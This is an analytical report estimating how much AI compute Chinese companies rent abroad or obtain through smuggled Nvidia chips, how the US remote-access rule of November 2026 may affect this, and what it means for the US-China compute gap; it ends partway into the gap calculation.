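Chinese companies probably rent about 1 million H100-equivalents in data centres outside China. That is more than either ChinaTalk's or Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute. Cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, so estimates range from 670,000 to 9 million. Since November 19, 2026, US rules have required licences for the larger rentals.

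### How rental works and why it was legal

A Chinese company that rents chips abroad uploads its code and data, runs its jobs remotely and downloads the results. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has leased H100s in Malaysia from Aolani Cloud since February 2025. According to The Decoder, Aolani said its customers do not own the chips or have any claim over them.

Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned capacity in contracts of five to seven years. Such contracts could help a small operator grow very fast. Tom's Hardware reports that Aolani had about $100 million in hardware when it planned a $2.5 billion cluster for ByteDance, and that it was unclear who was paying for the cluster.

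Rental was legal because BIS did not treat it as an export. In January 2009 it concluded that its export rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent an H100 that it would have needed a licence to buy.

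US officials have known about this gap for years. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have treated overseas leasing to Chinese customers as a violation, according to TechSpot, but the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 without enforcing it. The House of Representatives has twice passed a bill to control remote access, and the first version stalled in the Senate. Tan suggests that Washington may have waited because rentals earn money for American companies, may give US intelligence agencies a view of Chinese AI work, and leave the government with a threat it can use later.

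In August 2026, BIS was mapping how Chinese AI companies rent Nvidia chips abroad, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. The review followed the release of Moonshot's model Kimi K3.

### The known clusters

Press reports give chip counts for four deals. The table counts each chip as 2.5 H100e and gives each deal's status when the press reported it. The ByteDance figures come from Tom's Hardware and the others from Tan.

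| Customer and location | Chips | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, through Aolani in Malaysia | about 36,000 B200s | 90,000 | planned |
| Tencent, through a Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 | $1.2 billion deal signed |
| ByteDance, in Indonesia | over 7,000 B200s | 17,500 | under consideration |
| INF Tech, in Indonesia | about 2,300 Blackwells | 5,750 | in use |

Together these come to about 151,000 H100e, or 15% of the million that Chinese companies probably rent. Most of the rest may be in one cluster that the US company Oracle runs for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor. The cluster could have reached the equivalent of 250,000 Nvidia B300s, or about 625,000 H100e, by the summer of 2026. That would be almost as much compute as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025.

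Megaspeed has about 86,000 chips to rent to Chinese customers, excluding those that Nvidia's 2025 audit could not find. These would equal 86,000 H100e if they were all H100s and 215,000 H100e if they were all B200s. Alibaba also trains models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, but Tan does not say how many.

Together, these clusters would hold roughly 860,000 to 990,000 H100e. A total of a million is therefore plausible even without a large hidden market, but only if operators have finished every planned cluster and Chinese customers use all the capacity. The figure for the end of 2025 was probably lower, because some of the largest clusters were still planned or growing.

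### ChinaTalk's simulation

ChinaTalk's median for remote access is 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Zakaria built the estimate up from individual clusters:

1. Each known project got a range of possible sizes. The range is narrow for INF Tech, whose chip count is public, and the Oracle cluster in Johor is the largest source of variation.
2. American, European and other Asian data centres got similar ranges, based on tender documents and press reports.
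3. A multiplier, also with a range, accounts for rentals that nobody has discovered.

If the known clusters held 700,000 H100e, an invented figure, multipliers of 1.5 and 2.5 would give totals of 1.05 million and 1.75 million. Nobody has measured the true multiplier, just as nobody has measured the detection rate in Epoch AI's smuggling model. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would say. ChinaTalk knows even less about neoclouds, the smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

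Because the multiplier can only raise the total, it can't correct for clusters that open late or that Chinese companies share with other customers. If the simulation counts planned clusters at full size, its median is a better estimate for 2026 than for the end of 2025, the date of ChinaTalk's other figures.

ChinaTalk's second estimate started from demand. Nick Corvino estimated that China would need about 2.8 million H100e to train and serve its models. Subtracting the 1.8 million inside China leaves about a million for remote access. Corvino and Zakaria did not compare numbers until both had finished, so the two estimates are independent. The check is still weak, because Corvino calls the demand estimate the less precise of the two, and any error in the estimate of compute inside China changes the remainder. Using Epoch AI's figure for smuggled chips instead of ChinaTalk's, for example,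 would lower it to about 800,000.

### The range from 670,000 to 9 million

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set a lower and an upper bound. The upper bound starts from everything the main US chip companies have sold:

1. They sold about 20 million H100e worldwide from 2022 through 2025.
2. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million.
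3. Removing what cloud companies have set aside for leading US AI labs leaves about 11 million.
4. After a closer look at Nvidia's smaller customers, about 9 million remain available for rent.

The 9 million figure is the total supply that China could draw on, so Chinese companies would reach it only if they rented every chip and left none for other customers. ChinaTalk's median estimate is about 11% of that supply, and King's lower bound is about 7%.

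The lower bound of 670,000 H100e comes from reports of actual rentals, and King thinks the true number is probably close to it if those reports are accurate. Journalists can't have found every deal, so the true number is more likely to be higher than lower, unless many of the reported clusters are unfinished. King cites ChinaTalk's similar figure as support, but both estimates rely on public reports and probably count many of the same clusters.

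King says that remote access at the lower bound of 670,000 H100e would raise China's compute by over 60%. That implies a base of at most 1.1 million H100e, well below ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. With ChinaTalk's base, the lower bound would add 37% and ChinaTalk's median estimate would add 56%.

### The forecast of 2.8 million for 2027

In October 2026, the South China Morning Post reported a forecast that Chinese companies' remote access to foreign chips would grow from about 1 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) attributes the forecast to IFP. IFP expects the combined total of Chinese chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services to rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100e.

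Remote access would then grow from 22% of China's accessible compute to 32%, and would provide over two-fifths of the increase. ServerNews does not explain how IFP estimated the rented part. IFP's starting figure is so close to ChinaTalk's median that it may not be a separate estimate.

The growth is plausible given the size of the contracts. The planned Aolani cluster would add 90,000 H100e, so 20 contracts of that size would account for the increase. But IFP made its forecast before the United States restricted these rentals.

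### Whether rented chips can train models

Latency, the delay as data travels between China and a data centre abroad, probably doesn't prevent Chinese companies from using most of the compute they rent for large-scale training. The chips that have to exchange results during training all sit in the same rented cluster. The engineers in China only need to send instructions and receive progress reports and the finished model. ChinaTalk disagrees, saying that latency probably rules out large-scale training on rented chips.

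The delay is short. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, and Johor is roughly 4,500 kilometres from Beijing, so a round trip would take at least 45 milliseconds, and somewhat longer over real cables. That hardly matters to an engineer monitoring a month-long training run or a user waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer.

A lab can't simply train one model on both smuggled chips in China and rented chips in Malaysia. Latency would slow the training, because chips in each country would have to wait for data from the other at every step. The lab would also have to send huge amounts of data through long-distance cables.

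Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The planned Aolani cluster would have about five times the rated compute of the 50,000 domestic chips that Meituan probably used to train LongCat 2.0. At the same efficiency, the cluster could finish that training run in about six days instead of 33.

The size of each cluster is a more serious limit than distance. A million H100e spread over dozens of sites can't train one model the way a single cluster of that size could. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells are enough to adapt an existing frontier model, according to Tan, but far too few to train a new one.

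### Data rules and the risk of losing access

A commenter on ChinaTalk's article thought China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle than latency. These restrictions matter less for the first stage of training, which uses mostly public text, than for later work that uses records of what Chinese users asked and did.

They also make it harder to serve Chinese users from abroad, since every question a user types is data that would leave the country. Serving users in China is most of the business of the country's large cloud companies, which earn 90% to 95% of their revenue at home, according to the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Rented chips are therefore most useful for training and for serving customers outside China. A company that needs powerful chips for its users in China has a stronger reason to buy smuggled ones.

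Renters can also lose access if the US government changes its rules. A cloud company may then have to cut off a customer at short notice, even in the middle of a seven-year contract. The government can't end the use of a smuggled chip this way, though the chip may break down without support from Nvidia.

Renting also raises privacy concerns. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, but Tan notes that they technically can, and that US law lets the government collect intelligence on foreigners from American providers. Tan thinks this is why Chinese companies seem to prefer data centres outside the United States. Some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, need the chips physically present, so renting can't replace smuggling for those.

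### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the new controls. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, which is unusual. The rule applies to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to such companies. The threshold is a combined total processing performance of 12 million. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million on this measure with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s or 300 B200s. INF Tech's cluster is more than seven times the threshold, and the planned Aolani cluster is almost 120 times.

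An operator can't avoid the limit just by spreading chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that it also applies to "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and work as a unified whole. To stay below the limit, Aolani would have to split its planned cluster across about 120 unlinked sites, which ByteDance could not use together for one training run.

The rule also covers chips that operators already have. An operator needs a licence for the change of use if its data centre later starts to provide significant compute to Chinese companies. Data centres that did so before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Officials will decide case by case, so they may approve some rentals.

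Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media or products in online shops, are exempt. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose apps depend on these systems. It will be hard to enforce unless operators check what their customers run, because the same chips can run recommender systems and train language models.

Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. US-based companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Oracle could therefore still ship chips to its own data centres in Malaysia without a licence, but it would need one if it knew the chips would provide significant compute to ByteDance.

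### What the rule may do to rental

The rule will probably slow the growth of rental more than it reduces existing use, at least at first. Operators need licences before chips can ship to new clusters of the size that Chinese companies want. Operators that already have their chips can apply to continue, and those that don't plan to buy more may not worry much about the threat of future export restrictions. IFP's forecast of 2.8 million H100e now looks too high unless US officials approve many licences or enforcement is weak.

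Chinese companies could get around the rule by renting through shell companies that hide who the customer is, because the supplier's duty to get a licence depends on what it knows. They could also rent chips inside the United States, because the new restrictions cover only exports to overseas data centres. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage this.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that the US compute lead over China in 2027 would rise from 6 times to 12 times if the United States effectively restricted remote access and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences. If US compute were unchanged, Chinese companies would have half as much compute as they would otherwise. Remote access makes up about a third of IFP's total for the end of 2027, so restricting rentals could account for most of the reduction. Rhodium Group considers a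 less consistent policy more likely, partly because officials worry about Chinese retaliation.

### What the rule may do to smuggling

The licence requirement should make diversion harder. The five countries include Thailand, Singapore and Malaysia, where several of the known smuggling cases took place, and a front company there now needs US approval before it can receive advanced chips. On November 23, the Commerce Department also added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies.

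But the limits on rental will also increase demand for smuggled chips. If Chinese companies lost access to a million rented H100e and replaced a tenth of that with smuggled chips, they would need another 100,000 H100e, about a fifth of Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling in 2025. Data centre operators that lose their Chinese customers may also have a reason to sell servers to smugglers, if they can't easily rent them to anyone else.

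Smugglers could also move to countries outside the five. C4ADS has already traced shipments through two of these, Vietnam and India. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them or tighten their access to chips. Smuggling is more likely to fall if the new licensing checks work well and officials approve enough rentals to keep demand for smuggled chips down. If officials refuse most rentals but have too few staff to check exports, smuggling could grow.

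## Adding up the sources and computing the smuggled share

At the end of 2025, smuggled chips made up about a quarter of the AI compute in mainland China by ChinaTalk's figures, and over a third by Epoch AI's. Combining Epoch AI's smuggling estimate with ChinaTalk's fuller count of all other chips gives a third, which is probably the best single figure. Weighting chips by memory speed instead of arithmetic speed lowers the share to between 12% and 19%. Among the most powerful Nvidia chips in the country, about four-fifths are smuggled.

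### The share at the end of 2025

For compute inside China, the calculation is:

smuggled share = smuggled ÷ (smuggled + legal imports + domestic chips)

For accessible compute, the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad join the total on the right.

| Figures used | Smuggled H100e | Total H100e | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In China, ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 1,819,000 | 25% |
| In China, Epoch AI | 660,000 | about 1,800,000 | about 37% |
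| In China, Epoch AI for smuggling and ChinaTalk for the rest | 660,000 | 2,027,000 | 33% |
| Accessible, ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 2,845,000 | 16% |
| Accessible, Epoch AI for smuggling and ChinaTalk for the rest | 660,000 | 3,053,000 | 22% |

Epoch AI lists alleged diversions totaling 282,000 H100e, which it describes as roughly a quarter of what China imported legally or made at home. This implies about 1.1 million H100e from legal and domestic sources, and about 1.4 million in total. The alleged diversions are therefore about 20% of the total.

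The base of 1.1 million seems to leave out the smaller Chinese chipmakers. In ChinaTalk's count, legal imports and Huawei's chips come to 1.16 million, and the other Chinese makers add 203,000. Leaving them out explains most of the difference between 33% and 37%. The larger gap, between 25% and 33%, comes entirely from differences in the smuggling estimates.

ChinaTalk's 25% is also slightly low because it is based on the sum of two yearly medians. When Epoch AI combined ChinaTalk's yearly estimates properly, the median number of chips was 378,000, about 6% more than the sum of the yearly medians. Raising the compute estimate by the same percentage would give about 480,000 H100e and a share of 26%.

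Repeating the calculation with Epoch AI's current ownership data could count smuggled chips twice, because the dataset now includes them. If the dataset's total for China is 1.8 million, adding another 660,000 for smuggled chips would produce a smuggled share of 27% instead of 37%.

The estimate of rented compute affects the smuggled share more than any of these corrections. With ChinaTalk's range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e for rented compute, smuggled chips make up 19% of accessible compute at the low end and 12% at the high end. King's lower bound of 670,000 gives 18%, and King's upper bound of 9 million, which is the whole supply available for rent, would give 4%.

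Grunewald wrote in November 2026 that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. ChinaTalk's medians give 52%, and combining its smuggling estimate with King's lower bound gives 45%, so Grunewald's claim fits the other estimates well.

### Which inputs move the share most

The number of smuggled chips is by far the largest source of uncertainty. If everything else stays at ChinaTalk's central figures, the smuggled share ranges from 12% to 50% across ChinaTalk's interval for smuggling. If smuggling stays at 452,000 and legal and domestic chips move together to the ends of their intervals, the share ranges only from 21% to 32%.

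Epoch AI's interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled chips gives a share of 21% to 59% on its own base and 18% to 54% on ChinaTalk's. The share rises more slowly than the number of smuggled chips because those chips also add to the total. Doubling the number from 660,000 would raise the share from 33% to 49%.

Among the other inputs, the number of 910Cs Huawei made affects the smuggled share most. If Huawei had made only 300,000 instead of 650,000, the share would be 29% with ChinaTalk's smuggling figure and 38% with Epoch AI's.

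The customs gap that Juniewicz found between Malaysia and China allows a rough check that does not depend on a detection rate. If the whole gap were smuggled AI servers, those servers alone would make up 9% to 12% of the compute in China. For the smuggled share to be below a tenth, at least part of the gap would need an innocent explanation, and there would have to be very little smuggling by other routes.

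At the other extreme, SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, or roughly 2.1 million H100e, excluding the models that Nvidia designed for Chinese customers. Those chips would be just under half of the compute in China in November 2026, the date of the estimate. The share would be 61% if the restricted chips had all arrived by the end of 2025, before China acquired many other chips.

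Congressional hearings in December 2026 did not narrow the range. Jensen Huang "could not, or would not" tell senators how many chips had reached China, according to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

### Weighting chips by memory bandwidth

H100e measures arithmetic, so it gives little credit to the H20, whose strength is fast memory. Another way to add up the chips is to weight each one by its memory bandwidth:

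bandwidth equivalents = number of chips × (memory bandwidth of the chip ÷ memory bandwidth of an H100)

According to the manufacturers' specifications, memory bandwidth is about 3,350 gigabytes per second for the H100 and H800, 4,000 for the H20, about 2,000 for the A100 and A800, and about 8,000 for the B200. AMD's MI308X has about 5,300. Huawei's 910C has 3,200, and the 910B, which has half as many memory stacks, has about 1,600. Comparable figures for the smaller Chinese makers are incomplete, so the table uses an assumed average of 1,000.

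| Source | H100e | Bandwidth equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Legal H20s | 224,000 | 1,786,000 |
| Other legal imports | 239,000 | 365,000 |
| Huawei | 701,000 | 907,000 |
| Other Chinese makers | 203,000 | about 357,000 |
| Smuggled, ChinaTalk | 452,000 | about 446,000 |
| Total | 1,819,000 | about 3,861,000 |

Measuring the chips by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed lowers the smuggled share from 25% to 12%. The smuggled chips count for about as much as before, since a B200 has about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of an H100 and 2.5 times the arithmetic speed. But each H20 counts for eight times as much as before, and H20s now supply almost half of the total.

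Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips, which is larger and includes more Blackwells, gives a share of 16%. The share reaches 19% if all the smuggled chips from the H100's generation were H200s, which have faster memory. Leaving out the smaller Chinese makers, as Epoch AI's base seems to do, would raise the 19% to about 20%. Doubling the bandwidth assumed for those makers' chips would lower ChinaTalk's share by only about one percentage point.

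Inference depends on both memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed, so the smuggled share of inference capacity should lie between the bandwidth result and the H100e result, which are about 12% and 25% on ChinaTalk's figures.

### Training and the most powerful chips

The smuggled share is higher when chips are compared on training, because Huawei's chips perform further below their ratings there. Cunningham's model implies that China's 910Cs are worth about 180,000 H100s for training, not 499,000. Changing only this figure raises the smuggled share to 30% with ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate and 39% with Epoch AI's.

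If every other Chinese chip fell short by the same proportion, the shares would be 36% and 46%. Little evidence supports that proportion outside Huawei, so those results are closer to an upper limit than a central estimate. They also don't account for any smuggled chips that are idle for lack of repairs.

Smuggled chips dominate once the count includes only Nvidia chips of the H100's class or better. By the end of 2025, China had legally bought just one such model, the H800, in a quantity worth 116,000 H100e. The smuggled share of this group is:

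- 80% with ChinaTalk's estimate, which treats all the chips smuggled in 2024 as H100s or similar;
- 85% with Epoch AI's estimate, after removing the A100s that it assumes smugglers carried in 2024.

These results depend much less on the exact amount of smuggling. Even at the low end of each interval, smuggled chips would be 62% of the group using ChinaTalk's interval and about 71% using Epoch AI's. Leaving out the H800 because of its slower connections would raise the share to nearly 100%. The share would also be nearly 100% for Blackwell chips alone, since the United States never allowed their sale to China.

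Legal H200 deliveries have since reduced the smuggled share. Adding 40,000 to 100,000 H200s, the plausible range for deliveries to the mainland by November 2026, lowers ChinaTalk's estimate from 80% to between 68% and 74%. The true share is probably higher, because this calculation leaves out chips smuggled in 2026.

Rental matters more here than in the overall total because the clusters abroad contain mostly powerful chips. If all the rented compute in ChinaTalk's estimate were in this class, smuggled chips would supply 28% of the high-end Nvidia compute that Chinese companies can use, or 36% with Epoch AI's estimate. Chinese companies can therefore get more of these chips by renting than through smuggling, but almost all the ones available to them on the mainland are smuggled.

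### If Huawei's TSMC dies count as illicit

Huawei's chips count as domestic in all the shares so far, although TSMC made many of their logic dies in breach of US export controls. Counting the chips with those dies as illicit leaves the total unchanged but makes the illicit share much larger.

| Share of Ascend compute from TSMC dies | Illicit share, ChinaTalk's smuggling figure | Illicit share, Epoch AI's smuggling figure |
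|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 33% |
| Half | 44% | 50% |
| All | 63% | 67% |

The last row is probably too high, because SMIC was making dies as well, and the middle row is only an illustration.

By ChinaTalk's figures, if TSMC dies supplied more than about two-thirds of the Ascend compute, more than half of the compute in China would have come from breaches of the chip controls. China could still have had some of that compute if the controls had held. SMIC might have made some of the missing dies, and Huawei could have put its stockpiled memory into chips built around them.

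### Shares of each year's new compute

Grunewald and Fist estimated the smuggled share of the compute that China acquired in 2024 alone. Their median estimate is 10% of training capacity (range 1% to 40%) and 6% of inference capacity (range 1% to 30%). The other chips in their total are legally imported H20s and Huawei Ascends, whose dies came from SMIC or TSMC. The inference share is presumably lower because H20s are much better at inference than at training.

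The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* quotes a higher estimate from Grunewald, in which smuggled chips made up between a tenth and a half of China's training capacity in a single year. The bottom of that range equals the median above.

The 10% share now looks low. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for smuggling in 2024 is about 103,000 H100e, so a 10% share would mean that China acquired around a million H100e that year, but ChinaTalk counts only 1.37 million from legal and domestic sources from 2020 to 2025.

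A rough split of ChinaTalk's stock by year gives higher shares. It assumes two-thirds of the H20s arrived in 2024 and the rest in early 2025, and that the smaller Chinese makers supplied 65,000 H100e in 2024 and 100,000 in 2025. Huawei's 910Bs are counted mostly in 2024 and its 910Cs in 2025. The 2026 row uses forecasts and partial data, explained below.

| Year | Legal and domestic H100e | Smuggled H100e | Smuggled share |
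|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 370,000 | 140,000 to 159,000 | 27% to 30% |
| 2025 | about 730,000 | 312,000 to 480,000 | 30% to 40% |
| 2026 | about 1,080,000 | 310,000 to 625,000 | 22% to 37% |

The split of H20s between years is a guess, but putting all of them in 2024 would change the smuggled shares for 2024 and 2025 by at most about four percentage points. In both estimates for 2025, smuggled chips make up a larger share of new compute than of the total stock, because the stock also includes the A100s, A800s and H800s that China bought legally before 2024.

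### A forecast for 2026 and what happened

Grunewald forecast that, excluding rentals, China would acquire compute equal to about 320,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, or 800,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 375,000 to 1.5 million. Smuggling was a small part of the forecast because Grunewald expected large numbers of H200s to enter China legally.

| Source | Forecast for 2026, H100e | Later evidence, H100e |
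|---|---|---|
| Legal H200s | about 480,000 | 40,000 to 100,000 in the mainland by November |
| Huawei chips made in China | about 200,000 | 880,000 expected for the year |
| Smuggled chips, plus Ascends made illegally abroad | about 120,000 | 310,000 to 625,000, smuggled chips only |

The H200 forecast has been far too high so far, mainly because Beijing held back imports. It would turn out too low if, before the end of the year, China released the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong.

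Huawei seems to have done much better than Grunewald expected, judging by Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 for the full year.

The smuggling estimates are based on the suspicious server trade that Nanos and colleagues identified, worth at least $11 billion in 2026. At the price and mix of chips in the Supermicro case, that would buy 625,000 H100e. The customs category also covers ordinary servers, so the lower estimate assumes that only half the money was spent on AI chips. By either estimate, smuggling brought in more than twice as much compute as the forecast included for smuggled chips and illegally made Ascends combined.

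Adding 70,000 legal H200s and about 130,000 H100e from smaller Chinese makers to Huawei's output gives the 1.08 million in the yearly table. The estimate for the smaller makers comes from doubling IDC's first-half shipments and applying the old conversion rates, so it may be low if they now sell better chips. Smuggling would have to fall to about 190,000 H100e for its share of new compute to match the forecast's 15%.

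If smuggling stayed at Epoch AI's 2025 level of 480,000, its share of the year's new compute would be 31%, and its share of the total stock would hardly change. Huawei's growth would have roughly replaced the H20s that China could no longer import. Releasing the Hong Kong stockpile would have a larger effect, lowering the smuggled share of the end-of-2025 stock from 25% to 19% using ChinaTalk's figures, or from 33% to 25% using Epoch AI's smuggling estimate.

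### Checking the total against demand

Nick Corvino's demand estimate for ChinaTalk approaches the total from the work that China's chips have to do:

1. Serving all users takes about 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Business customers account for about 50,000 of this, the largest single part. Corvino reached that figure by assuming that Chinese business use is about 40% of the US level.
2. Deployed inference chips are busy about 55% of the time, so this work needs about 431,000 H100e.
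3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. Each training chip provides about 2,336 hours, because clusters train for about four months a year at 80% utilisation. That requires another 128,000 H100e.
4. Together these come to about 558,000. Corvino divides by 20%, the assumed utilisation of all the chips China has ever bought, to get 2.8 million.

The result almost matches ChinaTalk's count of 2.84 million accessible H100e, but it depends largely on the assumed utilisation. At 30% utilisation, the total would be 1.9 million H100e, and the 452,000 smuggled H100e would make up 24% of it. At 10%, the total would be 5.6 million and the smuggled share 8%.

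The last step also appears to count idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all purchased chips that are in use at a given moment, so he should divide only the compute in use by 20%. That compute is 237,000 H100e for inference plus about 34,000 for training, averaged over the year. The total is then 1.4 million H100e instead of 2.8 million. At 10% utilisation, it would be 2.7 million.

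The 20% could instead mean the share of chips that companies have put into service. The arithmetic would then be right, but four-fifths of the chips would be in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation. That is hard to believe when buyers pay up to twice the manufacturer's price for smuggled chips.

The close match between ChinaTalk's two totals therefore only weakly supports either. The smaller total of 1.4 million would be below the count of chips inside China, leaving no room for rental. Corvino's inputs are too uncertain to reject the supply count on that basis, especially since he admits that surveillance and military uses are largely guesswork. His demand estimate also cannot be used to test the smuggled share directly, because demand for compute does not show how companies obtained it.

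### Checking the total against China's official figure

A reader asked ChinaTalk whether an official figure of 1.59 million petaflops for the end of 2025 changed its estimate. A petaflop here is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. The figure appears in the *Digital China Development Report (2025)*, which China's National Data Administration published in full on June 8, 2026. Xinhua reported that the figure is for FP16, or 16-bit, arithmetic.

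The precision matters because chips do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. An H100 performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so the official total equals about 1.6 million H100s. Treating the total as an 8-bit figure would give only about 800,000. China Daily (2026) reported the same total in January, from a vice minister of industry, without stating the precision. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), an English account of the June report, also omits the precision.

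That is reasonably close to the supply counts:

| Count of compute in China, end of 2025 | H100e |
|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, without smuggled chips | 1,367,000 |
| Official figure, converted at 16 bits | about 1,607,000 |
| ChinaTalk, with smuggled chips | 1,819,000 |
| ChinaTalk, with Epoch AI's smuggling estimate | 2,027,000 |

Subtracting the first row from the second gives an unreliable estimate of China's smuggled compute: 240,000 H100e, or 15% of the official total. The legal and domestic count could range from about 955,000 to 1.67 million H100e if both parts were at the same end of their intervals. The remainder would then range from less than zero to about 650,000, nearly as much as Epoch AI's median.

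The official figure may also include older or weaker chips that ChinaTalk left out, and it may exclude chips that companies have bought but not yet installed. Operators may or may not report smuggled chips. If operators add up advertised speeds that assume the chip can skip zeros, the official total would overstate how fast their chips run ordinary calculations.

The growth of the ministry's total in 2025 is another reason for caution. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) reports a total of 788 exaflops at the end of June, so it doubled in the second half of the year. That increase equals about 810,000 H100e, compared with full-year figures of about 550,000 for Huawei's output and 312,000 to 480,000 for the smuggling estimates. Operators may have installed many chips that they had bought earlier, or the ministry may have started counting more facilities.

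Gu reported in February 2025 that the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur expected China to reach 1,037 exaflops that year, about a third less than the official figure. If that figure assumes 16-bit precision, it equals about 1.05 million H100e, which is less than ChinaTalk's count excluding smuggled chips. But it was a forecast, and Gu did not state the precision.

Older official totals do not help trace the change. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), the previous edition of the report, gives 280 exaflops for all computing power, measured with 32-bit arithmetic. An H100 is about 15 times slower at standard 32-bit operations than at the 16-bit operations used for AI, so comparing the two editions directly would greatly exaggerate the growth.

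By the end of March 2026, the ministry's total had reached 1,882 exaflops, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The three-month increase equals about 295,000 H100e, or 1.2 million a year at the same pace. That is close to the 1.08 million that legal and domestic sources may supply in 2026, so the official figure may leave out most smuggled chips. However, a count that included smuggled chips would also have risen by about this much if chips were installed a few months after delivery.

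## How much smuggling narrows the compute gap with the United States

At the end of 2025, the United States had about 13 times as much AI compute as China had from legal imports and domestic chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips reduces the US lead to about 8 to 1, and adding the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad reduces it to about 5 to 1. The lead has probably grown in 2026, because the United States has added compute much faster than smugglers could move it into China.

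### World, US and Chinese totals

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, which covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Most of the database's estimates have 90% intervals that span a factor of about two. The interval for smuggled chips spans a factor of more than five, so the smuggling estimate is much less certain than the sales figures in any comparison.

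Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, or about 1.1 million H100e, not counting smuggled or rented chips. Their share has fallen over time. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

The best source for the US total is a database of chip imports that Epoch AI released in October 2026. Epoch AI finds that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Taking 72% of 20 million H100e gives 14.4 million for the United States.

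That figure is approximate because the import data run into 2026. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the US share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of that year, so the US share at the end of 2025 may have been a little below 72%. But Epoch AI had earlier put it at about 75%. Any share between 68% and 75% gives a US lead of 12 to 14 times before smuggling.

### Whether the import data include smuggled chips

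Almost all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, whichever company designed them, so Epoch AI can track most of the world's supply through customs records of Taiwan's exports and other countries' imports. Chips made in China for Chinese buyers may never cross a border, so Epoch AI uses production estimates to add them.

Customs records don't identify smuggled chips, and whether a smuggled server appears in China's total depends on which country's records an analyst uses. Chinese and Taiwanese records disagree even more than Chinese and Malaysian ones. According to Nanos and colleagues, the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports shipping to China, because China attributes imports to the country where they were made.

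If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan's export records would list Malaysia as the destination, but China's import records would show the server arriving. Chinese import records would therefore include many smuggled servers, along with ordinary ones that contain no AI chips. They would miss chips that travel in luggage or under false labels.

The size of China's share suggests that the import data include many smuggled chips. China's 10% of the world total of 20 million H100e is 2 million. ChinaTalk's count of legal and domestic chips is 1.37 million H100e, or about 7% of the world total, and adding Epoch AI's 660,000 smuggled H100e brings it to 10%. The match could be a coincidence, because the import data cover a longer period and may include weaker Nvidia cards that the other counts leave out. Even so, adding 660,000 to the 10% share risks counting many chips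 twice.

According to 何, the import data also show that China had about 18% of the world's AI chips. Since China had 10% of the compute, its average chip had about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

### The ratio with smuggled and rented chips

The basic calculation is:

US lead = US compute ÷ (Chinese legal and domestic compute + smuggled compute)

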